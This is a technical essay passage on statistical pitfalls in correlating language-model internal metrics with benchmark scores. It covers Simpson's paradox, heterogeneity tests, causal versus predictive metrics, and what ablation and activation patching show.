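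This pattern is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each group disappears or reverses in the combined data. It arises here because Humanity's Last Exam has the highest stiffness scores and by far the lowest benchmark scores. Neither direction of the correlation is good evidence about routing, because the stiffness score depends mostly on the number of random draws.

Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, found the paradox in a much larger sample. The contest asked for measures that predict how well image classifiers generalize, and its organizers released about 150 trained models. The models came in groups, and those in each group had the same depth (number of layers) and differed only in training settings such as batch size and weight decay.

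Martin and Mahoney compared two kinds of metric computed from the weights. Their scale metric is the logarithm of each weight matrix's norm, averaged over layers. The norm measures how strongly the matrix can stretch its input, and according to traditional learning theory, better models should have smaller norms. Their shape metric is the power-law exponent $\alpha$ that Zou and colleagues later used on language models, averaged over layers. For this metric, theory predicts that better models have a lower $\alpha$.

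One of the contest's two tasks used 54 models trained to recognize house numbers. Within groups of models of equal depth, $\alpha$ fell as accuracy rose, as predicted. When Martin and Mahoney pooled the groups, $\alpha$ rose with accuracy. The scale metric contradicted the theory within groups and agreed with it only in the pooled data. In the other task, with 96 models, neither metric's trend reversed. Some of the trend lines fit the data poorly, and Martin and Mahoney suspect that one group of models was overtrained.

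An engineer tuning the training settings of a network with a fixed depth needs the trend within each depth group, while someone choosing between shallow and deep networks needs to know how the groups differ. A single pooled correlation is unreliable for either choice because it also depends on how many models of each depth are in the sample.

### How much correlations vary by chance

Even correctly separated correlations vary between samples. The usual way to judge this variation is Fisher's transformation,

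$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

which gives a quantity with a roughly normal distribution and a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ for $n$ independent models. For $r = 0.5$ and 20 models, $z$ is 0.549 and the standard error is 0.243. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives a 95 percent interval from 0.07 to 0.77. One domain could show 0.2 and another 0.7 when the true correlation is 0.5 in both.

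With three models the standard error is $1/0$, so the method gives no interval. The exact distribution shows that if two normally distributed quantities are unrelated, a sample of three is more likely to give a correlation near 1 or −1 than one near 0, and it gives a correlation beyond ±0.8 about 41 percent of the time. If we took three separate samples of three models, the highest and lowest correlations would be at least as far apart as 0.07 and 0.80 about 78 percent of the time. The DBES correlations therefore vary as one would expect if specialization had no relation to performance in any domain.

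Industrial psychologists faced the same kind of problem when studies of similar tests kept finding different correlations with job performance. According to DeGeest and Schmidt (2011), from about 1925 into the 1970s they took this as evidence of "situational specificity", the idea that how well a test predicts job performance depends on the workplace. In 1977 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter proposed that much of the variation might not be real.

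Suppose a test has a true correlation of 0.3 with performance in every workplace, and each study has 50 workers. About 95 percent of the studies would find correlations between 0.02 and 0.53. Only a little over half of all the studies would find a statistically significant correlation, so a reader might conclude that the test works in some workplaces and not in others. Hunter and Hunter (1984) report that most findings of low validity were artifacts of this kind, due mainly to small samples.

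Validity generalization, the method that grew out of this work, estimates the variation that sampling error and other artifacts would produce and subtracts it from the observed variation. Schmidt and colleagues (1993) describe three refinements that together reduced the average estimate of the remaining standard deviation from 0.150 to 0.106. They list six more artifacts they could not correct for and conclude that the results are consistent with true variation close to zero.

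The estimate doesn't fully support that conclusion. If the average validity were 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.106 would put the middle 80 percent of workplaces between about 0.36 and 0.64, a range wide enough to matter to an employer. The six remaining artifacts might account for this variation, but nobody had measured their effect. Some later researchers also concluded that the field had overcorrected for one artifact, the narrow range of scores among people already hired, and so made tests look more valid than they were.

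Employment studies were at least numerous and tested different workers. Studies of language models often use the same few models in every domain, which makes it much harder to tell real variation from chance.

### Other reasons for different correlations

Fisher's formula assumes independent models, so it gives too narrow an interval when some of them are related. Suppose a sample has 20 models in four families of five, and two models from the same family correlate 0.8 on both the metric and the score. As a rough guide, the 20 models then provide as much information about the correlation as $20/(1 + 4 \times 0.8^2)$, or about 5.6, independent ones. The interval around a correlation of 0.5 widens from 0.07 to 0.77 to about −0.58 to 0.94.

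A correlation can differ between domains because one domain's benchmark has fewer questions. Fewer questions make the scores noisier, and noise pulls a correlation toward zero. If a model has an 80 percent chance of solving any AIME-style problem, its score from a single attempt at 30 problems has a standard error of 7.3 points. With 400 questions, as in the LiveCodeBench sample in DBES, the standard error is about 2 points. Developers reduce the error by averaging many attempts, as DeepSeek did with 16 answers per question. But averaging attempts at the same 30 problems doesn't account for how the model would have done on 30 others.

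The models scored 17.2, 17.7 and 18.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, and these differences are small compared with the noise. If the test had 1,600 questions, the number DBES uses, each score would have a standard error of about one point, and half a point would be eight questions. The correlation of 0.80 depends on these differences, so a few answers could reverse it.

**Restricted range.** A correlation also shrinks when the models in a sample are too similar. Sackett and colleagues (2021) describe the equivalent in hiring, where researchers validate a test on a group with a narrower range of test scores than the applicants. If the correlation is $r$ among all models, and the spread of the metric in the sample is a fraction $u$ of its full spread, then under the standard assumptions the sample will show

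$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

A correlation of 0.6 falls to 0.35 if the index has half its full spread in the sample, and to 0.18 if it has a quarter. If an index varies widely between models on medical text but little on code, the same underlying relation would look stronger in medicine.

**Ceiling effects.** When every model does well on a benchmark, the scores can't show which is better. With the corrected figures, the three models score between 87.5 and 93.9 on AIME, so about two problems separate the best from the worst. Near the top of the scale, a large improvement in ability may also add only a few points. Researchers often adjust for this by converting accuracy $p$ to $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which makes a rise from 90 to 93 percent count about as much as one from 50 to 60, but the conversion can't recover differences that the test is too easy to detect.

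### General ability and preparation for the test

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzes this pattern with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation. The first component accounts for about half of the variation across benchmarks and gives positive weight to all of them. A much smaller second component is associated with good results on agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and weaker results on vision and advanced mathematics. The models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the title. This second component is only borderline significant. Epoch AI also used scores from similar models to fill in missing ones, which may have made the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

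A general factor can make correlations differ between domains even if a metric has no specific connection with any of them. Suppose a metric correlates with scores only through general ability, and its correlation with general ability is 0.6. If general ability correlates 0.9 with mathematics scores and 0.5 with legal scores, the metric will correlate 0.54 with mathematics and 0.30 with law. This difference doesn't show that the metric reflects something specific to mathematics. A researcher can check for a domain-specific connection by controlling for each model's average score on benchmarks outside the domain.

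Preparation for particular tests also causes differences. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) ranked 61 models from six families on 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after giving every model the same fine-tuning for each benchmark. Agreement between rankings was measured with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after the fine-tuning, so two benchmarks agreed on an average of about 88 percent of pairs, up from 76 percent.

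After the fine-tuning, agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.55 to 0.84. At the earlier level of agreement, a metric could have correlated well with one benchmark and poorly with the other. The fine-tuned models' scores also varied mostly along a single component, which accounted for 86 percent of the variation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the other components in scores measured without this fine-tuning may reflect how much each model had already trained on similar tasks.

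The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and most of the tests were multiple-choice, so the result may not hold for larger models on longer tasks. Equal preparation may also remove differences that matter to users, since a buyer who plans to use a model without further training needs to know how good it already is. Still, if the developers who favor concentrated routing also train heavily on mathematics, a specialization index will correlate with mathematics scores but not with legal ones, even if routing has no effect on either.

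### Real differences between domains

Some differences between domains are real. Concentrated routing might help a model recall facts but do little for multi-step reasoning. To find such an effect, a researcher has to know what each benchmark requires, which may not be clear from its name.

In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and checked the main results in two other models. They defined ten abilities, such as deductive reasoning and recall of stored knowledge, and had a language model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. They found the feed-forward weights that mattered most for each ability, set about 1 percent of these weights to zero, and measured how much accuracy fell on ten benchmarks. GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, depended most on the weights for stored knowledge and for understanding relationships in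 a text, and only moderately on those for quantitative reasoning.

The ability labels are also uncertain, because weights found with multiple-choice questions may be partly involved in handling that format. But Kim and colleagues found that benchmarks with similar names often had different profiles, so a correlation with "mathematics" may depend on which mathematics benchmark is used.

Accuracy can also be uneven within a single benchmark. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) grouped the questions in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks by how similarly a model responds to them, and measured how evenly accuracy was spread over the groups. In ARC-Easy, a test of school science, biology questions dominate the total and hide results in physics, chemistry and geography. A metric's correlation with the ARC-Easy score would therefore mostly be a correlation with accuracy on biology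 questions.

### Testing for heterogeneity

A researcher who wants to compare two domains can use Fisher's $z$. If the domains used separate samples of $n_1$ and $n_2$ models, the difference between the two values of $z$ has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1-3}+\frac{1}{n_2-3}}$$

With 20 models in each domain, the standard error of the difference between the two Fisher-transformed correlations is 0.34. If the correlation is 0.5 in one domain, it would have to be below about −0.12 in the other for the difference to be significant at the 5 percent level. Detecting a true difference between correlations of 0.5 and 0.2 with 80 percent probability would take about 134 models per domain.

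For more than two domains, the standard test is Cochran's $Q$. It adds up the squared distances of each domain's $z_i$ from their weighted average $\bar z$, and weights each one by its sample size:

$$Q = \sum_{i=1}^{k}(n_i-3)(z_i-\bar z)^2$$

If all $k$ domains have the same true correlation, $Q$ will average about $k-1$. A related statistic, $I^2 = (Q-(k-1))/Q$, set to zero if negative, estimates the share of the observed variation that isn't due to sampling error.

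Suppose a metric correlates 0.6 with scores in mathematics, 0.5 in code, 0.3 in science, 0.1 in law and −0.1 in medicine. The table shows how the conclusion depends on the number of models.

| | 20 models per domain | 60 models per domain |
|---|---|---|
| $Q$ (significant above 9.49) | 7.1 | 23.7 |
| $I^2$ | 43% | 83% |
| Average correlation | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 95% prediction interval | −0.47 to 0.81 | −0.62 to 0.87 |

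With 20 models per domain, even this wide spread is compatible with a single true correlation, so a nonsignificant $Q$ doesn't show that the domains are alike. $I^2$ nearly doubles in the second column, although the correlations are the same. It measures the proportion of the variation that is real, not the size of the real variation, so a high $I^2$ doesn't prove that the differences are large.

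The prediction interval is more useful to someone with a new domain in mind, because it estimates the range in which that domain's true correlation would fall. It uses the variance of the true values between domains, $\tau^2$. When every domain has $n$ models, a common estimate is

$$\tau^2 = \frac{Q-(k-1)}{(k-1)(n-3)}$$

The interval is then $\bar z \pm t\sqrt{\tau^2+SE^2}$, converted back to a correlation, where $SE$ is the standard error of the average and $t$ comes from the $t$ distribution with $k-2$ degrees of freedom. In the example, both intervals run from clearly negative to strongly positive, so an average of 0.30 would be almost useless for predicting the metric's correlation in a domain such as finance.

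All of these calculations assume separate samples, but studies such as DBES use the same models in every domain. If a few unusual models raise the correlation in one domain, they will probably raise it in the others, so the errors are correlated too. When the true correlations are near zero, the correlation between two domains' errors is roughly the correlation between their metrics multiplied by the correlation between their scores. If those are 0.9 and 0.8, the errors correlate at about 0.72, and chance produces a $Q$ only about 28 percent as large as the standard test assumes. The test will therefore miss some real differences, and the average correlation will look more certain than it is. Counting related models as independent inflates $Q$ and can make chance differences look real.

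One remedy is to resample whole model families at random, recalculate every domain's correlation for each new sample, and see how much the differences between domains vary. This works only with a reasonable number of families. Another is a multilevel model, which estimates the effects of models and domains together. For model $m$ in domain $d$, it might be

$$Y_{md} = \alpha_d + u_m + (\beta+b_d)X_{md} + \varepsilon_{md}$$

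where $Y$ is the score and $X$ the metric. The term $\alpha_d$ absorbs the difficulty of the benchmark, which removes the problem with pooling, and $u_m$ absorbs the model's general ability. The average slope is $\beta$, and the spread of the $b_d$ is the heterogeneity. It helps to split $X$ into a model's average over all domains and its departures from that average. One slope then shows whether more specialized models do better, and the other shows whether a model does better in the domains where it is more specialized. Even so, three or four domains are too few to estimate a spread of slopes well, and no statistical method can make up for having only three models.

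For the DBES correlations, $n-3$ is zero, so every weight in $Q$ is zero and the test can't be done.

### What varying correlations can support

Suppose a study with enough independent models found that the correlation varies between domains, and that reliability, range and general ability didn't explain the variation. That would be a good reason not to use one forecasting formula for every domain. A developer would have to validate the metric separately for each use, and might look for the property of the tasks that explains the variation.

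A metric whose correlation with performance differs across task domains can still be a predictor in some of them. If it reliably forecasts new models' mathematics scores but not their legal scores, it is a predictor of mathematics scores. Wang and colleagues are right that such a metric isn't a universal predictor, though few useful measurements predict performance in every domain.

Correlations that vary across domains would not show that the metric is diagnostic either, because they are just as likely for a metric that measures nothing. For example, the names "Qwen3-235B", "DeepSeek-R1" and "GLM-4.6" have 10, 11 and 7 characters. Across these three models, name length correlates −0.97 with published scores on AIME, −0.99 with those on LiveCodeBench and 0.72 with those on Humanity's Last Exam. These correlations vary more than those for routing specialization, but name length is not a diagnostic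 dimension of a model. Conversely, a sound diagnostic metric might correlate equally with every benchmark, or with none.

Differences in correlation between domains can support a diagnosis if the diagnosis predicts a particular pattern in advance, because the data could then contradict it. If an index measures how far a model reserves experts for medicine, and such experts help, then the index's value on medical text should correlate more strongly with medical scores than with legal ones, after controlling for general ability. DBES has routing data for medicine and law, the two domains with the highest routing specialization in most of its models, but its correlation analysis includes no scores from either.

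## Must a metric capture a cause in order to predict?

A metric can predict performance without contributing to it, for example when longer training raises both. Such a prediction may fail once conditions change. Two papers tested predictions on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, meaning inputs that differ systematically from the training data, and reached seemingly opposite conclusions. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) found internal patterns that predict a model's behavior even though some of those patterns work against that behavior. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) found that the most reliable predictors of a correct answer are features that help cause it.

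### Two rules for the same data

Li and colleagues trained 270 small Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ symbols of a string of length $n$. A counting rule accepts the string if $o(n)=c(n)$. A nesting rule also requires $o(j)\geq c(j)$ at every position, so that no bracket closes before it has opened. Half of the training strings, such as "(())", satisfied both rules and the other half satisfied neither, so a model could classify them all correctly with either rule.

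The 1,000 OOD strings have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an improper order, like "())(". A model that only counts brackets accepts all of these strings, while one that checks nesting rejects them all. OOD accuracy is the share of these strings that a model rejects.

The models had one to three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three levels of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Each combination had 15 random variations. All the models reached at least 99 percent accuracy on familiar strings, but 66 accepted every OOD string and only three rejected them all. Another 18, all with one layer and no weight decay, accepted any OOD string that began with an opening bracket, a shortcut they did not use on familiar strings.

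The researchers also studied 79 models that turn English statements into questions. They share one design and differ essentially only in their random seeds. In "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", the first auxiliary verb is also the main clause's auxiliary, so a rule that moves the first auxiliary to the front and a rule that moves the main clause's auxiliary both give the right question. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", only the second, hierarchical rule produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

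### Attention heads as forecasts

An attention head gives each token in the text a weight that determines how much information the head takes from that token. In the bracket models, Li and colleagues examined the weights at the end of the string, where the model makes its prediction. They call a position a violation if more brackets have closed than opened by that point. A head is hierarchical if its weights separate violations from other positions in at least 80 percent of the strings that contain both.

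Most of these heads are of two types. Violation-detecting heads always give violations more weight. Sign-matching heads, which are far more common, do so only when the last position in the string is itself a violation, and otherwise favor the positions that aren't violations.

The forecast was that a model with at least one hierarchical head on familiar strings would follow the nesting rule on new ones. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with such a head rejected more than half of the OOD strings. Only 68 percent of the models that rejected more than half had such a head, so the forecast missed about a third of them.

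In the question models, the corresponding head puts more than 0.2 of its attention on the main clause's auxiliary. Of the 79 models, 59 had this head, and 76 percent of those favored the hierarchical rule on new sentences. Of all the models that favored the rule, 85 percent had the head. These percentages imply that about 53 models, or 67 percent, favored the rule, so predicting it for every model would have been right nearly as often as predicting it only for models with the head.

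Li and colleagues also tested forecasts on bracket models they had not used for fitting. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing nesting models from the others, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Predictor | Random held-out models | Held-out depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head on familiar strings | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

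On random held-out models, the training settings predicted the rule better than any internal metric did. Even the 0.85 for hierarchical heads partly reflects depth, because one-layer models never had these heads and never learned to nest. In the right-hand column, all the models in a test group have the same depth and weight decay, so the settings could hardly have done better than chance. The 0.73 shows that the heads help distinguish models trained in nearly the same way, so it is the best evidence of incremental validity.

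### Removing a predictor can improve performance

To test whether the heads carry out the nesting rule, Li and colleagues ablated the models' attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. In models with violation-detecting heads, OOD accuracy fell, as expected if those heads help to check nesting. In models with sign-matching heads, accuracy rose, even though the two types of head correlated about equally with nesting.

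Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6 percent on average, so the improved models had not started rejecting everything. Ablating one head at a time, or replacing each head's attention with its average pattern, gave similar results. Sign-matching heads are thus like fire engines, which are more numerous at more damaging fires even though they reduce the damage. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads are a by-product of learning to nest, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

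This reversal appears only when the researchers classify heads by their behavior on OOD strings. The forecasts in the table used heads classified on familiar strings, and ablating those heads tends to lower OOD accuracy in models with either type. Heads can also change type between familiar and OOD strings. A quarter of the heads classified as sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favored violations on OOD strings. The experiment therefore shows that a pattern can correlate with a rule while suppressing it, but not that the heads used in the forecasts suppress it.

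The question models are a clearer case of prediction without an evident cause. Their hierarchical heads gave some information about the rule a model would follow, but ablating those heads changed average OOD accuracy by less than one percentage point and left accuracy on familiar sentences perfect.

Across the bracket models, the effect of ablation on familiar accuracy had a correlation of only 0.24 with its effect on OOD accuracy. Li and colleagues conclude that a component's causal role can depend on the data. The correlation would probably have been low anyway, because ablation barely changed accuracy on familiar strings, and a narrow range of effects weakens a correlation. But a researcher who had tested only familiar strings would have concluded that attention patterns hardly matter, which is false for the OOD strings.

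### Predicting which answers are correct

Huang and colleagues studied mainly one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to predict which of its answers were correct. They used five tasks:

- naming the person who appears only once in a sentence
- deciding whether a price lies within a given range
- naming the country a city is in
- answering multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU
- following an instruction not to reveal anything about the Harry Potter books.

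For each task, they began with a simple causal account of how the model produces the answer. In the city task, the name of the city leads to an internal representation of the country, which leads to the answer. To locate this representation, they copied part of the model's activations from a run on one question into a run on another. If the rows of $Q$ are perpendicular directions of length one that span the part to be copied, the new activations are

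$$r_{\text{new}} = (I-Q^\top Q)\,r_{\text{base}} + Q^\top Q\,r_{\text{source}}$$

They searched for the $Q$ that changed the answers as the causal account predicts. In the city task, the run that receives the copy should name the country from the source question.

Their first method, counterfactual simulation, uses a new question as the source. Suppose the model answers "Peru" to a question in an unfamiliar format. The method copies the model's country representation from that run into runs on several questions that the model is known to answer correctly. If those runs also produce "Peru", the answer probably came from the model's usual mechanism and is likely to be right. The score is the average agreement over the runs. The method requires the model's answer and many extra runs, but no answer key.

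Value probing takes less computation. It trains a linear classifier to identify the country from the located representation and uses the classifier's confidence as the score. Low confidence may mean that the representation lies between those of two countries or is unlike any in the classifier's training data.

They compared these methods with the probabilities the model assigns to its own output, and with probes trained directly to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. The table shows the AUC for one out-of-distribution setting per task. For output probabilities, it shows the best result from four ways of using them.

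| Task and change | Output probabilities | Probe at last prompt token | Probe at causal feature | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names: Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Prices: different currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Cities: unusual examples in prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| MMLU: a distracting extra option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter: longer passages | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

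Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of ten out-of-distribution settings and raised the average AUC by 13.84 percent over earlier methods. Value probing was less consistent, with an AUC of only 0.61 on the Chinese names.

Counterfactual simulation differs from the earlier methods in both its procedure and the feature it uses, so its success doesn't show how much the feature's causal role contributes. A fairer comparison applies the same kind of probe at the causal feature and at the last prompt token. On MMLU and the Harry Potter task, the causal feature is at the last prompt token, so the two probes use essentially the same activations. In the other three tasks, the probe at the causal feature did better in all six OOD settings, by 0.11 on average. On reworded name questions, however, a probe on background features outside the causal account reached 0.75, compared with 0.67 for the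 causal feature.

The advantage of causal features also depended on how far conditions had changed. In one version of the city task, the prompt began with two example cities from the same country. With examples from Vietnam, the model's accuracy fell only from 90 to 89 percent, and output probabilities predicted correctness as well as counterfactual simulation did (both had an AUC of 0.93). With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72 percent. The best AUC for output probabilities dropped to 0.74, while the AUC for simulation stayed at 0.93.

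A causal role didn't guarantee good predictions, though. Some representations in early layers strongly affected the answer but poorly predicted whether it was correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these representations easily, whether or not it goes on to make a mistake.

### Comparing models and comparing answers

The two papers' results are compatible because the papers compare different things. Li and colleagues compared models, so a hierarchical head can help forecast a model's rule because the training that produces nesting also tends to produce the head, even if the head doesn't contribute to nesting. Huang and colleagues compared answers from the same model. Those answers share the same training history, so a predictor has to reflect something that happened while the model processed that particular question. A feature that helps produce the answer is a natural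 candidate.

Li and colleagues forecast OOD behavior using only attention on familiar data, whereas Huang and colleagues examined activations while the model processed the OOD question.

Researchers would have to ask both questions at the same level to find a real conflict. They could test whether the attention pattern on a particular string predicts whether a bracket model classifies that string correctly, or whether language models with a stronger causal link between the country representation and the answer do better on unfamiliar questions. Neither paper did this. Correlating specialization indices with benchmark scores compares models, so Li and colleagues' experiment is the closer precedent. But that experiment used 270 models with systematically varied training, while DBES correlated its indices with scores for only three models.

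Huang and colleagues' methods assume that a feature located on familiar questions has the same role on unfamiliar ones, but Li and colleagues found that ablation effects transferred poorly. The assumption may have held in most of the five tasks because the OOD questions changed the wording, language or format but not the task itself.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Causal evidence can also fail to predict the result of another intervention. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether finding a fact inside a language model shows where to change it. The study located facts by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. In one example, the model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". Adding noise to the words "Space Needle" reduces the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Causal tracing then restores the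 original activations in a few layers at a time and measures how much of the probability returns.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" used ROME to edit the weights of one layer of GPT-J at a time, so that the model would give a new, false answer for each of 652 facts. If causal tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best in layers with large tracing effects. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8 percent.

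A ceiling effect probably accounts for part of this result. ROME's average success was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5 percent of the variation. That left more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

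They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model carries in others. Tracing shows which activations carry a fact during an ordinary run, but an editor needs to know where changing the weights will be most effective. Joshi and colleagues conclude more generally that researchers making a causal claim should specify the quantity it estimates, the interventions it covers and the conditions under which it transfers.

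Later work shows that tracing can be unstable. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), the model's knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris appeared at layer 12, 16 or 20 depending on the prompt's wording. A measure that varies this much can't precisely identify the best layer to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) found that the best layers for editing overlapped with but didn't exactly match those that tracing identified, so it chose layers by testing edits directly. Some work still relies on tracing. *Moir* (2026), for example, used it to select the layers to edit in six models.

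Conversely, a successful edit is only weak evidence of where a behavior is located. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) selected the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. A simple edit for truthfulness worked much better at these heads than at random ones. But when the researchers searched for the best edit at each location, random heads often worked just as well. Of 24 heads chosen at random and edited one at a time, five gave results as good as fine-tuning across the whole model.

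Localization can still help make edits to a model last. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) edited three language models to associate certain athletes with different sports, then retrained the models on the true sports of half of those athletes. The models recovered up to 63 percent of the supposedly forgotten information about the other half when the edits had targeted components found by causal tracing, but only about 20 percent when the edits had targeted the layers that look up facts about an athlete.

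Guo, Syed and colleagues found those lookup layers by drawing on earlier work on how models recall facts, then training probes to detect where information about the sport rapidly becomes readable. Probes show only correlation, but here they were better for finding where to make a lasting edit than causal tracing, which measures the effects of an intervention. A sound theory of the mechanism may have mattered more than the type of evidence.

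In all these studies, the true location of a fact was unknown. *LACUNA* (2026) introduces a test in which researchers choose which weights will store certain information before the model learns it. They can then check a localization method against the known location, not just against other methods' results.

### Is prediction enough?

In the philosophy of science, instrumentalists hold that a theory's purpose is to predict observations, while realists hold that it should also describe what produces them. Li and colleagues take the instrumentalist side. Someone deploying a model needs to know where it will fail, and a reliable sign of failure is useful even if it doesn't cause the failure.

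They add that other sciences also rely on correlations, such as the link geneticists draw between red hair and tolerance to painkillers. Interventions can also mislead. Editing a gene can activate a protein that suppresses tumors, so the cells that survive may be those with a defective version of it. Ablating part of a neural network could likewise disturb processes the researcher did not mean to test.

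Causal findings also do not always transfer. Lee and colleagues describe a refusal feature that researchers identified in chat-formatted text. The feature failed to generalize when the same model processed ordinary web text.

The causal side's main argument is that a correlation depends on the mix of cases in the sample. An invented example based on the sign-matching heads shows how. Let $C$ be how strongly training favors nesting, $M$ the strength of the sign-matching pattern, and $Y$ the model's tendency to nest:

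$$M = C + e \qquad\qquad Y = 2C - 0.5M + u$$

Here $C$, $e$ and $u$ are independent, and $e$ has a variance of 1. Strengthening the pattern directly always reduces nesting. But if $C$ has variance $v$, the best-fitting line for predicting $Y$ from $M$ has a slope of

$$\frac{1.5v-0.5}{v+1}$$

When $v$ is 1, the slope is 0.5, so a stronger pattern goes with more nesting. If the next set of models has more uniform training and $v$ falls to 1/3, the slope is zero and the pattern no longer predicts nesting. Below 1/3, the slope is negative. The forecast therefore fails even though nobody has interfered with the pattern and the equations haven't changed.

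If the pattern helped nesting, with $+0.5M$ in place of $-0.5M$, the slope would be at least 0.5 for any value of $v$. A researcher who knows that the direct effect is positive, and that nothing else links the pattern with less nesting, can therefore trust the direction of the forecast in a new sample. But this assumes that the effect itself stays the same, and Li and colleagues' ablations and the refusal feature both suggest that it may change when the data change.

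A metric that isn't a cause should keep predicting if new models vary in the same ways as the models used for fitting, and if nobody has tried to change the metric itself. Choosing among training runs that differ only in their random seeds may meet these conditions. A researcher can test how far a forecast extends by holding out whole training settings. When Li and colleagues did this, the AUC for their heads fell from 0.85 to 0.73.

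Causal evidence matters more when new cases differ in ways that could stop the metric from predicting the outcome, as with the examples from Suriname. It is necessary when someone plans to change the property the metric measures, for example by weakening the balancing penalty to raise a specialization index. That evidence has to come from a similar intervention on similar data.

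## What do ablation and patching show about necessity and sufficiency?

Researchers who intervene on language models mostly use ablation or activation patching, and they often describe a component as "necessary" or "sufficient" for a behavior based on the result. Barez and colleagues call a component necessary if the behavior disappears without it, but some studies use a much weaker criterion. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) takes any fall in the probability of an idiom's figurative reading to imply that the altered component is necessary for that reading, so a fall from 80 to 79 percent would be enough.

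### How the tests work

In an ablation test, a researcher measures a model's performance on a set of prompts, then runs the same prompts again with one component's activations replaced by a neutral value, such as zero or their average over many prompts. The later layers recompute from the altered activations. If performance collapses, the component was necessary for the model's performance on those prompts.

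To test whether a circuit is sufficient, the researcher keeps the suspected circuit running, ablates everything else, and measures how much of the original performance remains.

Activation patching replaces activations with those from another prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes two directions, denoising and noising.

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome", and save its activations.
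2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Louvre is in", which it completes with "Paris", and save those activations too.
3. For denoising, run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activations with those from the clean run. If the model now answers "Rome", those activations were sufficient to restore the behavior.
4. For noising, run the clean prompt with the component's activations from the corrupted run. If the model stops answering "Rome", the clean activations were necessary to maintain the behavior.

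The usual measure is a difference in logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. The difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a difference of 3 means that one token is about 20 times as likely as the other.

Patching can find only the components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. A component that represents "the answer is a city" would be equally active for the Colosseum and the Louvre, so swapping its activations would change nothing, even if the model couldn't answer without it. Ablation might find it, but would also disrupt anything else the component does.

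### AND circuits and OR circuits

Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy circuits to show why noising and denoising can give opposite results. In each circuit, components A and B feed component C, and only C feeds the output. C works only if both A and B are correct in the AND circuit, while one of them is enough in the OR circuit.

| Intervention | AND circuit | OR circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Break A alone | Behavior lost | Behavior survives |
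| Break A and B | Behavior lost | Behavior lost |
| Restore A alone | Still broken | Behavior restored |
| Restore A and B | Behavior restored | Behavior restored |

A and B are each necessary but not sufficient in the AND circuit, and each sufficient but not necessary in the OR circuit. A researcher who only breaks components one at a time would find all of the AND circuit but miss A and B in the OR circuit. Restoring components one at a time would find A and B in the OR circuit but miss them in the AND circuit.

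C passes both tests in both circuits because everything goes through it, so passing them doesn't show that C does most of the computation. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, an imaginary model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and produces the answer. Restoring the neuron's saved output is enough to restore the behavior, because that output already reflects the information the head copied. In the extreme case, a model's final activations at the last position are both necessary and sufficient for its next token, whatever the task, so finding this explains nothing about the computation.

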